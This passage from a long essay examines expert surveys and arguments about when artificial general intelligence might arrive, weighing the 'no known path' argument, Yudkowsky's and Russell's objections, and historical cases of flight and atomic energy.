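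Carelessness alone is a poor explanation, because careless people should err in both directions, but the automation date has come out more than fifty years later in all four rounds of the survey. An effect of the earlier questions is a better explanation. The same effect could bear on the no-path argument, because people who dwell on one difficult job notice everything that machines still cannot do, much as Brooks and Lee did when they listed the abilities that AI lacked. This is a guess, but Alexander similarly guessed that AI researchers expect their own job to be automated last because they know its difficulties from daily experience, and may imagine that writing a bestseller is simpler than it is.

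A subtler change of wording also affected the forecasts. The team asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half for the chance within 10, 20 or 50 years. Both groups were giving points on the same kind of probability curve, but those who were given fixed years consistently made later forecasts. In 2023 their 50% point was 34 years away, compared with 17 for the other group.

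The 2016 survey is too noisy to show whether AGI was 45 or 120 years off, but we can use it to check how confident the leaders should have been when they spoke for others. Holdren and Smith of the White House had called broad, human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. On the automation question, researchers gave a 10% chance within 20 years, which is consistent with that claim. On the question about tasks, they gave a 10% chance within only nine years, and therefore a higher chance within 20, even though the machines had to be better and cheaper than people.

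### Whether the leaders were typical

Grace and colleagues found that neither seniority nor number of citations predicted when a researcher expected high-level machine intelligence, but where the researcher had studied did. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it a 50% chance within 74 years. American-trained researchers who told reporters about the consensus of "the field" may have been describing the views of the people they had studied with.

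The results also depended on who was surveyed. The survey that the White House cited, by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that only 29 of its 170 respondents were leading experts, drawn from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Others specialised in general intelligence, and he expected researchers outside that speciality to be more cautious. According to Slate Star Codex, the most-cited group gave a later date for a 50% chance, 2050.

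Walsh then asked AI and robotics experts himself when computers would be able to do *most* human professions about as well as a typical person. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2061 and the roboticists' was 2065, close to what Grace and colleagues had found for machines that beat people at everything. Walsh's milestone should arrive well before theirs, so the similar dates are less reassuring than they would be if both surveys had asked the same question. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that non-experts gave a median of 2039, so the leaders were right that the public expected human-level AI sooner than specialists did.

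Martin Ford, a writer on automation, interviewed 23 prominent people in AI, including Ng, LeCun and Brooks, for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). He asked each for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen answered, most of them anonymously, and their average was 2099. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200. Of the speakers quoted above, Brooks came closest to putting AGI centuries away. Ford picked his interviewees for their prominence, and a few very late answers can pull an average up, so the poll is a poor measure of expert opinion. Still, his group expected AGI nearly four decades later than the 2016 respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task.

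### How the dates moved

Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed machine learning researchers again in late 2019. They reworded many of the questions and asked about machines that could do "every or almost every task" that people can do. The researchers gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2060. That date had barely changed since 2016, during the years when the leaders were making the no-path argument.

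AI Impacts repeated the original survey in 2022 with nearly identical questions (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022), and again in 2023 and December 2024. It published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures below for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The other figures come from the two papers led by Grace.

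| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance that machines beat people at every task | Years away at the time | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in little more than a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, in November 2022. The forecast date for automating all occupations moved later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. In 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two conferences held very similar opinions to the rest, so the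 change of sample does not explain the drop.

Forecasts for specific abilities changed much less than forecasts for AGI. Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to do 32 particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good history essay, and between 2022 and 2023 the predicted dates became only one year earlier on average. Of the 18 tasks also included in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers may have come to think that one general method would supply many abilities at once, as someone who saw a path to AGI would. Or the publicity around ChatGPT may have influenced their answers to a vague question about AGI more than their answers to precise questions about tasks.

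The survey also contained a rough check on these dates. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had moved toward human-level performance since they began working in it. In 2023, extending each person's estimated rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level. This is much closer to the 24 years they gave when asked directly about all tasks than to the 93 years they gave for all occupations. The calculation assumes steady progress, though, and nobody knows how long the last part will take.

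The later surveys probably leave out many of the people who were building the most advanced systems. AI Impacts itself thinks researchers at the leading companies are under-represented, Portfolio reports, because it finds respondents through publications and those companies have been publishing less. This could affect the forecast dates. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may see more of the newest systems, but they also have more to gain from being optimistic about them.

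### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, puts questions every month to a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out to record what they expect and why. The experts expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States and give roughly 15% of adults daily companionship, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. They thought that by 2040 it would be a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. None of these forecasts is a date for AGI, since AI could change the economy that much without matching people at every task.

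The panel includes people who study the economy rather than AI, and they may put more weight on practical obstacles than AI researchers do. One panellist, quoted by Gizmodo, told the institute that "radical change in major systems just takes longer than 4-5 years". Another expected bottlenecks in whatever areas AI had not yet mastered.

As a correction in *Introducing LEAP* makes clear, the institute asked panellists to predict how their colleagues would vote in 2030 on which scenario most closely matched what had happened. The average expert thought that 23% would choose the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes prizewinning novels. Gizmodo also reported this figure, but misread it as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen. An expert who was sure that AI would progress moderately could give the same answer if they expected a quarter of the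 panel to disagree with them about what had happened.

Experts have little forecasting record to judge them by, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that they cannot have one for AGI itself. In an earlier study by the institute, in 2022, experts predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035, according to Gizmodo. A Google system did it in July 2025. One miss doesn't show that experts' dates are always too late, but it is a reason not to treat a late median date as the cautious estimate.

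### What the dates leave out

Etzioni's poll and the AI Impacts surveys recorded dates and probabilities but seldom the reasoning behind them, so they don't show how many researchers relied on the no-path argument. A researcher who answered "2061" may have thought that nobody knew how to build AGI. He may also have known of a promising method and expected it to take decades, extended a trend in computing power, or picked a number that sounded reasonable. Many respondents had probably not reasoned about the question at length. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This makes it less likely that enthusiasts dominated the sample, but it also means that most respondents were experts in other subjects.

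Two later polls covered the premise itself, that researchers know of no way to AGI. AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Most of this group still thought something was missing, a decade after Ng told Splinter that human-level AI needed very different algorithms. The question covered only current approaches, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect researchers to find the missing idea within a year.

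In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether current methods could lead to AGI and when they expected it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough and 19.4% that they were enough. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share who thought a breakthrough necessary rose to 69.6% for superintelligence. Yet 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than most definitions, and 103 people are too few to represent the field.

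The two sets of answers overlap, however. Of the 103 people who took part, 54 said that AGI needed a breakthrough and 68 said that it existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have said both. Those people accepted much the same premise as Brooks and Lee, that an essential idea was still missing, but did not conclude that AGI was far off.

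## Does "far off" follow from "no known path"?

Someone who tells a pollster that AGI needs a breakthrough and will still arrive within five years is not contradicting themselves. Whether anyone knows a path to AGI is a question about what people know today, and when AGI will arrive is a question about the future. To get from one to the other, a person needs some further belief about how inventions happen. Written out in full, the no-path argument looks like this:

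1. Nobody knows a research path that leads to AGI.
2. If nobody knows a path to an invention, the invention is at least several decades away.
3. Therefore AGI is at least several decades away.

### The unstated premise

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the leaders of 2015 to 2019 usually stated only that no known path leads to AGI, and left out the premise that inventions without a known path generally take decades. Some gave separate reasons to expect a long wait, such as slow past progress, but none argued for the missing premise.

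Critics of Ng and Etzioni mostly accepted that no path was known. In a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had objected to Etzioni's poll, said of many human intellectual tools that "we just don't know how to make machines have them yet". He thought a lot of work remained, but he disagreed with Ng and Etzioni about what followed from this.

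The wait for AGI consists of the time until somebody finds a path and the lead time, which is how long it then takes to follow that path to the end. If nobody knows a path yet, the search isn't over, but we don't know how much longer it will take, and somebody could find a path next month. The argument therefore shows only that AGI is at least as far away as the shortest lead time we can't rule out. If inventions always take thirty years from the first visible path to the finished machine, AGI is at least thirty years away. If they sometimes take two, it might be only a little more than two years away. To conclude that AGI is centuries away, someone has to believe that lead times last centuries or have some other reason to think that the path will stay hidden for that long.

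How plausible the general claim about inventions is also depends on what counts as a path. If a path means, strictly, a plan that a team could start to follow right away, nobody had a path to AGI in 2015. But inventors often lack such a plan until they have nearly finished, so its absence is poor evidence of a long wait. If a path means, loosely, any promising idea about where to begin, having none would be much better evidence of a long wait, but the field had several. The argument looks stronger than it is when a speaker uses the strict meaning to show that there is no path and the loose meaning to show that the wait will be long.

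The speakers' expertise also covered only part of the argument. A leading AI researcher is very well placed to say whether the field knows how to build AGI, but how long inventions take after experts have failed to see a way is a question about the history of technology. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) makes a similar point about surveys, arguing that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems, not at long-term forecasting, and that their record of predicting progress in AI is "mixed at best".

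### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote the period's most detailed attack on the no-path argument. He was replying to people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI was closer. In articles by the heads of AI laboratories, he had noticed three usual reasons for thinking AGI was far off: the writers did not know how to build it with existing technology, they knew how much labour it took to get anything out of current systems, and they saw how stupid those systems could be because they worked with them every day.

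Yudkowsky argued that people say "I don't see how to do it" both when an invention is fifty years away and when it is two years away. Their state of mind hardly changes as the invention approaches, so we can't use it to judge how far away the invention is. His examples were Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who each doubted an invention within a few years of helping to make it. He did not claim that an invention always follows soon after an expert says "fifty years", since people had also said that flight was decades away when it really was. He thought that this is hard to see in history books because historians know which events turned out to be the important signs.

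One reader replied with a comparison to rolling a 20-sided die until you get a 1. Before every roll, including the one that finally produces the 1, you should expect to need 20 more on average. That last estimate turns out to be wrong, but it was reasonable when you made it. A researcher who says "fifty years" two years before AGI arrives might have been just as reasonable.

A long average wait for AGI is a poor reason to be calm about it, because AGI could still arrive soon. If an invention has the same small chance of arriving every year, an average wait of fifty years means a 2% chance each year and about an 18% chance within ten years. Someone who believes this can say that AGI is fifty years away on average, but not that it is at least decades away.

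Yudkowsky next objected that progress depends on the people who know the most, while most experts judge it by what they know themselves. Fermi stopped thinking a nuclear chain reaction was remote once he had seen all the relevant work and knew how to produce one. Physicists outside the project had learned nothing new, so they would still have thought it was fifty years off while the reactor was running. Yudkowsky compared this to a puzzle that looks less complete to people outside the leading group. He argued that knowing AGI was decades away would require knowing which pieces were missing and how hard each was to get, which people rarely know until the puzzle is almost finished.

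The objection is stronger against some speakers than others. Floridi was a philosopher, and the professional societies spoke for thousands of members who mostly worked on other things. It is weaker against LeCun and Ng, who had run research at two of the largest technology companies, in a field where many results were published within months. If anyone was close to a path, they had a fair chance of hearing about it. Another reader, who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did, made a related complaint. She granted that a laboratory might have made an advance in secret, but wrote that this way of talking left out the probabilities, because absence of evidence is still weak evidence. If someone were about to finish an AGI, we would expect at least some rumours and partial results, so each year without them should make us slightly more confident that nobody is.

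Yudkowsky then turned to how laborious current methods are. On Twitter he had asked how many years it took before one computer science student could match in a week the best neural network results of the whole research community. The most common answer was five. Students in 2017 could use better chips, better software and a few standard tricks to get results that researchers had worked hard for in 2012. So a person who estimates that AGI would take a lifetime to build with today's tools is estimating a project that nobody will carry out. Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy in 1933 sounded to Yudkowsky like the same mistake, since splitting atoms was laborious at the time.

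He added that top researchers would find their work hard and exhausting until AGI arrives, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard. Once something becomes easy, companies give it to somebody cheaper.

The Twitter replies came from people whose credentials Yudkowsky did not know, and they covered tasks that researchers had already managed once. Better tools made those tasks quick, but it is less clear that better tools supply new ideas, which Lee and LeCun thought were missing. Yudkowsky's point is enough to answer a researcher who says AGI is far off because training a network is painful, but not one who says a whole principle is missing.

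### The panel that fell silent

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is a story about a conference panel of famous AI researchers who, except for two who kept quiet, had been agreeing that AGI was very far away. During the questions, he asked them to name the *least* impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years.

After a silence, two panellists answered, much more tentatively than they had spoken about AGI. One said that a robot would not be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In an example LeCun gave on the AI Podcast, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is either too big, which makes "it" the trophy, or too small, which makes "it" the suitcase. A reader needs to know something about objects and sizes to get this right. The best programs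 were then scoring between 50% and 60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80% or 90% within two years. Within months, that forecast looked less likely to hold.

Yudkowsky concluded that the panellists had not been using a model of progress when they said that AGI was far off. Anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to say what will be impossible in two, and should have examples ready. He thought they had been saying what was expected of them, and started making real forecasts only when he asked his question.

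We have only his account of this, without names or a recording, and he had a side in the dispute. The question was also harder than it sounds, because he asked for the least impressive thing that would be impossible in two years. Anyone could have answered "AGI" if he had asked for just any example. Instead, the panellists had to work out exactly how far their certainty went, in public and without preparation.

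A researcher can also be unsure about each task but confident that AGI, which requires all of them, is not near. Suppose AGI needs 50 abilities, and each has an 80% chance of being within reach in two years. If the chances are independent, the chance of having all 50 is about one in 70,000. But if a single general method would supply all the abilities together, the chance could be close to 80%. The panellists' confidence was therefore reasonable only if they had some reason to think the abilities would arrive separately. The White House's council had offered the reason that every application so far had seemed to need its own methods, but by Yudkowsky's account the panellists gave no reason.

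He also suggested why a room full of experts might sound more certain than any of them was. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students answer questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, this fell to 10%. In five of the eight groups made up of three real students, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing. Everyone was trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but an alarm gets people to leave because it makes leaving socially acceptable.

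Yudkowsky thought that no event would ever do this for AGI. He thought the laboratory heads would believe AGI was close only when they personally saw how to build it, their work stopped feeling hard, and their systems impressed them in conversation. All three might happen only when AGI already existed. We can only guess whether researchers on a panel behave like students in a smoky room, but if they do, ten experts who agree in public are much weaker evidence than ten who each reached the same answer alone.

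### How much a missing path should change a forecast

Yudkowsky argued that we learn very little from "I see no path", and his critics argued that we learn something. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, lets us calculate how much. Suppose AGI is either 10, 30 or 100 years away, and we start by giving each an equal chance. We then learn that experts see no path. For each case, we multiply its starting chance by the probability that experts would see no path if that case were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

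The answer depends on those probabilities. If AGI is 10 years away, the chance that experts see no path today is the chance that its lead time is shorter than 10 years. Some invented numbers show how the evidence works. Suppose short lead times are common, so that this chance is 80%, and the corresponding chances for AGI in 30 and 100 years are 95% and 100%. Or suppose short lead times are rare, so that the chance in the 10-year case is only 20%.

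| True distance to AGI | Starting chance | Chance of seeing no path, if short lead times are common | Revised chance | Chance of seeing no path, if short lead times are rare | Revised chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 33% | 80% | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| 30 years | 33% | 95% | 35% | 95% | 44% |
| 100 years | 33% | 100% | 36% | 100% | 47% |

If short lead times are common, learning that experts see no path lowers the chance of AGI within 10 years only from 33% to 29% and raises the average wait from about 47 years to about 50. If short lead times are rare, the chance falls to 9%. The argument's defenders are therefore right that the lack of a known path is evidence for a longer wait. But for the chance to fall below 1%, we would have to be about 98% sure that experts would see a path ten years in advance.

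The evidence is even less useful for choosing between decades and centuries. In both versions, the 30-year and 100-year cases start out equal and end up almost equal, because experts would probably see no path in either case. Even if someone proved that every invention has a lead time of at least twenty years, this would rule out only the 10-year case, and AGI could still be thirty or three hundred years away.

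Someone might object that it is strange to start by giving each case an equal chance, and that AGI within 10 years was always unlikely. They could be right. A person who starts by giving it a 10% chance, and splits the rest evenly between 30 and 100 years, ends up at about 8% if short lead times are common. But this person had almost all of their confidence that AGI is far off before they heard about the missing path. They should give their reason for it, such as the slow progress of the past sixty years, so that we can judge it separately.

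An expert outside the leading group is likely to see no path even when one exists. If the chances of such an expert seeing no path are 95%, 99% and 100% in the three cases, then by the same calculation, their failure to see one lowers the probability of the 10-year case only from 33% to 32%. Asking a hundred more outsiders doesn't help much, because they have all read the same papers and lack the same information.

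### Counting LeCun's mountains

LeCun's picture of a row of mountains, with only the nearest in view, suggests another way to estimate the wait: multiply the number of obstacles by the average time each one takes. Suppose that average is five years, and that researchers must take the obstacles one at a time because they can't see the next until they have passed the one before. On these assumptions, LeCun's view allows for a wait of about 10 years if the two obstacles he could name are the only ones, or 250 years if there are fifty.

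The middle estimate depends on how we spread our guesses across the range. If every number of obstacles from 2 to 50 is equally likely, the middle value is 26, so AGI has an even chance of arriving within 130 years and only a 6% chance of arriving within 20. But we might instead treat the number as equally likely to be between 2 and 10 as between 10 and 50, which is a natural choice when we don't even know roughly how large a number is. AGI then has an even chance of arriving within 50 years and about a 22% chance of arriving within 20. Both are honest attempts to express the same ignorance, yet their middle estimates differ by 80 years.

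The assumption that researchers tackle the obstacles one at a time matters just as much. If all fifty were visible, different teams could work on them at the same time, and the total wait would be the time the slowest team took. If each obstacle took a random time averaging five years, the last of the fifty would be overcome after about 22 years instead of 250. LeCun would reply that nobody can work on an obstacle that nobody can see. That is true of completely hidden obstacles, but people were already working on some of the abilities on Lee's list, such as common sense and learning from few examples.

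It is also unclear how to count the obstacles, which LeCun called mountains. He named self-supervised learning as the first, but in the same conversation on the AI Podcast he said that it already worked for language. A system that has to fill in a missing word can give a probability to each of the 100,000 or so words in its vocabulary. Self-supervised learning worked badly for video, because far too many continuations are possible and nobody knew how to represent them all. A system trained to give a single answer averages them and produces a blur. Self-supervised learning could therefore be counted as one mountain, half climbed, or as two, one of them already climbed. LeCun did not think that language alone would be enough, because a machine also needs some lower-level perception of the world, and he expected that there were things no text would ever teach it. Someone who thought language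 was enough would have counted fewer mountains from the same evidence.

Russell also thought the timing depended on how many breakthroughs were missing. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that superintelligent AI "could arrive quite suddenly" if only one conceptual breakthrough was missing. He was fairly confident that several were, and his own timeline was about eighty years, longer than the typical AI researcher's. The economist Robin Hanson quotes these passages in his 2020 review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell was one of the best-known critics of the leaders' calm, yet he expected a longer wait than many of them did. He objected to treating such estimates as safe to rely on.

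### The burden of proof

Defenders of the argument can also say that the burden of proof lies with people who predict a new kind of machine. On this view, until those people explain how someone will build it, everyone else can carry on as if it were not coming. Brooks was especially impatient with opponents who told him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be. "That is not an argument," he wrote. He called their case "faith-based" rather than scientific because, once a technology is far enough from anything we know, people can claim whatever they like about it and nobody can refute them.

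The complaint also applies to people who confidently predict that AGI will arrive soon. Brooks made fun of the followers of "one particular Singularity prophet" who believed it would come in 2029. If they can't explain how AGI will be achieved, they can't justify that date.

If nobody can show that AGI will arrive by 2029, we should not believe that it will, but it doesn't follow that we should believe it won't arrive for decades. That claim is also a prediction, and anyone who makes it has a burden of proof too. This leaves us uncertain about the date, which is roughly where LeCun ended up.

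Sceptics wanted many of the people who worried about AI to prove a prediction they had not made. In MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell quoted a sentence from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom says it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is close. His argument also did not rely on predicting the date precisely. Someone who claims only that AGI might arrive within a few decades has to show that this is possible and not absurdly unlikely, which is much easier than showing that it will happen.

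A few experts suggested that such machines could not exist, which is the hardest position to support. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by the AI100 study based at Stanford, says that superhuman robots are not on the horizon "or probably even possible". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in October 2019, Russell complained that the report gave no argument or evidence for this. He couldn't imagine what the evidence would be, since it would have to show that no physically possible arrangement of atoms can outperform a human brain. He compared the claim to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected that AI researchers had united to defend their field because they felt under attack, though he found it odd to defend a field by saying it would never succeed.

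Brooks did not go this far, but he was confident that his opponents were underestimating how long AGI would take. He knew no more about the missing path than they did, so his case for a long wait has to rest on his other evidence, such as the stalled research on common sense.

### Whether to wait for a path

In his remark about Mars, Ng also said there was no point in working on dangerous AI until somebody could do so usefully. That practical advice does not depend on any date. Russell answered this kind of attitude in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, slides for a talk, with an imaginary exchange of emails. A superior alien civilisation warns humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. According to TIME, Russell used the same story in *Human Compatible*.

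Most people would agree that thirty years' notice of an alien landing is a reason to start thinking now. In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, someone who really believed that nothing could be done for thirty years ought to be alarmed, and ought at least to ask whether anybody else had an idea. The sceptics sounded relaxed, and he suspected that they had not looked very hard. He recommended that anyone who thought no useful work was possible first spend two hours trying to think of some. He also pointed to several papers describing research problems people could already work on.

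Russell's more careful reply was that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068. We would begin at once, because we could not know how long it would take to find a way to stop it. Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars seems silly partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas governments and companies were already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

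The alien and asteroid stories leave out much of what made Ng's position reasonable. The aliens announce when they will arrive and astronomers can calculate the asteroid's orbit, but nobody had a comparable way to date AGI. We also know what an asteroid is and roughly how it does its damage. In his review, Hanson instead used the comparison of a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500. Someone who took that warning seriously would have had no idea what to do about it. He wrote that engineers had almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures. Future AI might be many small services with narrow jobs instead of a single powerful agent, in which case much of the early work would have addressed the wrong kind of system. He thought the best way to prepare for such a vague danger was usually to build up general resources and wait.

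Hanson's comparison has its own weakness, because nobody in 1500 was trying to build a nuclear weapon. He also relied openly on a belief about lead time. He expected knowledge to build up gradually, so that people would "know a lot more a decade beforehand". Waiting is sensible if that is right and preparation takes less than a decade, but disastrous if preparation takes longer than the warning allows. Ng's practical claim therefore needs much the same unstated premise as the claim that AGI is far off. Someone who advises waiting can be relying on a long lead time even if they make no prediction about dates.

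How long the preparation would take depends on what it involves. Russell's *Human Compatible* quotes with approval a joke by Scott Alexander, in which the sceptics and the believers both think that a few bright people should start on the problem but that nobody should panic or ban AI research. Hanson replied that Russell was asking for far more. Russell wanted AI researchers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, the field's standard method, and to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. Russell saw the size of this change as the reason to begin eighty years early, while Hanson saw it as a reason to demand much better evidence first.

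Russell and Brooks might have agreed more easily about smaller projects. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) accepted that it was hard to work on controlling AGI and suggested practising on something simpler, such as a personal assistant or a smart home, or in simulations where a disaster would do no harm. Such work doesn't require anyone to know what AGI will look like. Brooks still doubted that the more ambitious part of Russell's programme, mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, would succeed. He argued that large teams working for years could not prove that a 1,000-line program was secure against hackers, and that people had lived for thousands of years with horses, which are stronger than humans and have their own desires, without any such proofs about them.

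Yudkowsky's last worry was that people who decide to wait never stop waiting. In MIRI's early days, he had noticed that people who donated one year would probably donate again the next, while those who planned to donate "next year" were often still putting it off a year later. He asked people who wanted to postpone AI safety work for a timetable stating what event would prompt them to start and what work they would then do. Hanson's decade of warning could be the start of such a timetable, but only if someone could say what they expected to see when the decade began.

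## Inventions that arrived soon after experts saw no way, and some that did not

The history of technology gives some evidence about Hanson's claim of a decade's warning. Powered flight, the nuclear chain reaction and champion-level computer Go all arrived within twenty years of a well-informed person calling them remote or hopeless. Fusion power has taken far longer than its supporters expected, and some older problems went unsolved for centuries. Yudkowsky used flight and fission against the no-path argument, but people often repeat the famous quotations about both more loosely than the evidence allows.

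### Powered flight

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers were flying. The usual source for this is Wright's own recollection, which *Great Aviation Quotes* places in a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, when he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro Club de France. He was joking at his own expense seven years after the event, and he added that he had "refrained from all prediction" ever since. But in January of that year, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he had told his friend Chanute, an engineer, that he still expected anyone else to need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. The Frenchman Henri Farman flew a circuit of more than a kilometre that same month.

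Wilbur Wright never thought flight was impossible. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* includes a May 1900 letter in which he told Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". In 1901 the brothers' second glider lifted much less than the published tables predicted, which left him without reliable figures for how much a wing lifts. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel and tested model wings in it. By the autumn of 1902 they could balance and steer a glider, so they could see a path to powered flight. They still needed mainly an engine and propellers. Their best flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, according to American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly*, and by October 1905 they had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. Once they could see a path, they took a little over a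 year to make the first flight and about three years to build a practical aeroplane.

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb had much stronger doubts and published them at the time. His essay "The Outlook for the Flying-Machine" appeared in the magazine *The Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. "We want a great discovery, not a great invention," he wrote. He reprinted the essay in 1906 in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*.

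Newcomb's main technical argument was that larger flying machines have more weight to lift per square foot of wing. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a machine, its weight increases eight times but its wing area only four times, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. A machine the size of a watch might fly around a room carrying a button, but enlarged copies would eventually be too heavy to lift themselves, let alone a man. Newcomb also couldn't see how a pilot would land, since the machine stays up only while it moves fast, and "once he stops he falls a dead mass".

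The arithmetic is right, but it applies only when a design is enlarged without other changes. Newcomb said so after Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that inventors could change the design as they made it larger. Newcomb also knew that a wing carries more the faster it moves, and he calculated that a surface ten feet square could hold up a man at a few hundred feet per second. He considered steam and electricity for power, while the Wrights used a petrol engine.

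Unlike the AI leaders of 2015 to 2019, Newcomb stated the general belief behind his forecast. He held that, as "an almost universal rule", people solve a problem that defeated their predecessors only after discovering some means that those predecessors had not conceived of. For flight, he suggested a material a hundred times as strong as steel, or a way to reverse gravity. The rule was wrong about flight, since the Wrights succeeded with familiar materials, better measurements and a good method of steering. Newcomb was looking for a discovery in physics, so he would not have recognised the Wrights' 1902 glider as the path to flight even if someone had shown it to him.

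American Heritage notes that the press and public still did not know about the Wrights when they stopped flying in October 1905. In a 1903 passage preserved by Today in Science History, Newcomb wrote that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the book he wrote only that this was "not impossible", so he had become more cautious after the Wrights had flown.

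### Nuclear energy

Physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy long before anyone knew how to release it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collected four decades of hopes and fears about this energy. Rutherford wrote in 1904 that a small quantity of matter would yield "an enormous amount of energy" if people could control how fast radioactive elements decay. But when H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel, Rutherford told an American audience in April 1914 that the idea did "not at present seem at all promising". In a letter to a friend he reasoned that if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". In fact, French scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium deposits in Gabon had sustained a natural chain reaction nearly two billion years ago.

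On 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, Rutherford dismissed newspapers' promises of boundless power from the atom as moonshine. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced.

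His exact words are uncertain. *The Times* reported him the next day as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine", according to the report quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). The reporter's summary in *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), used the phrase "the merest moonshine". A cable printed in New Zealand, the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), reported him as claiming that experiments had *proved* the hopes to be moonshine. Badash and colleagues quote a much more careful version, in which he spoke only of what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

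With that qualification, Rutherford was correctly saying that nobody knew a path to atomic energy, but without it he seems to be ruling atomic energy out. He may also have had a motive to sound discouraging. Badash and colleagues think wild speculation irritated him, but the historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, believes he was deliberately hiding that he foresaw a terrible weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* similarly describes him as afraid that people would release the energy before they had learned to live in peace, a fear he had expressed in public in 1916. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's statement was not an honest forecast.

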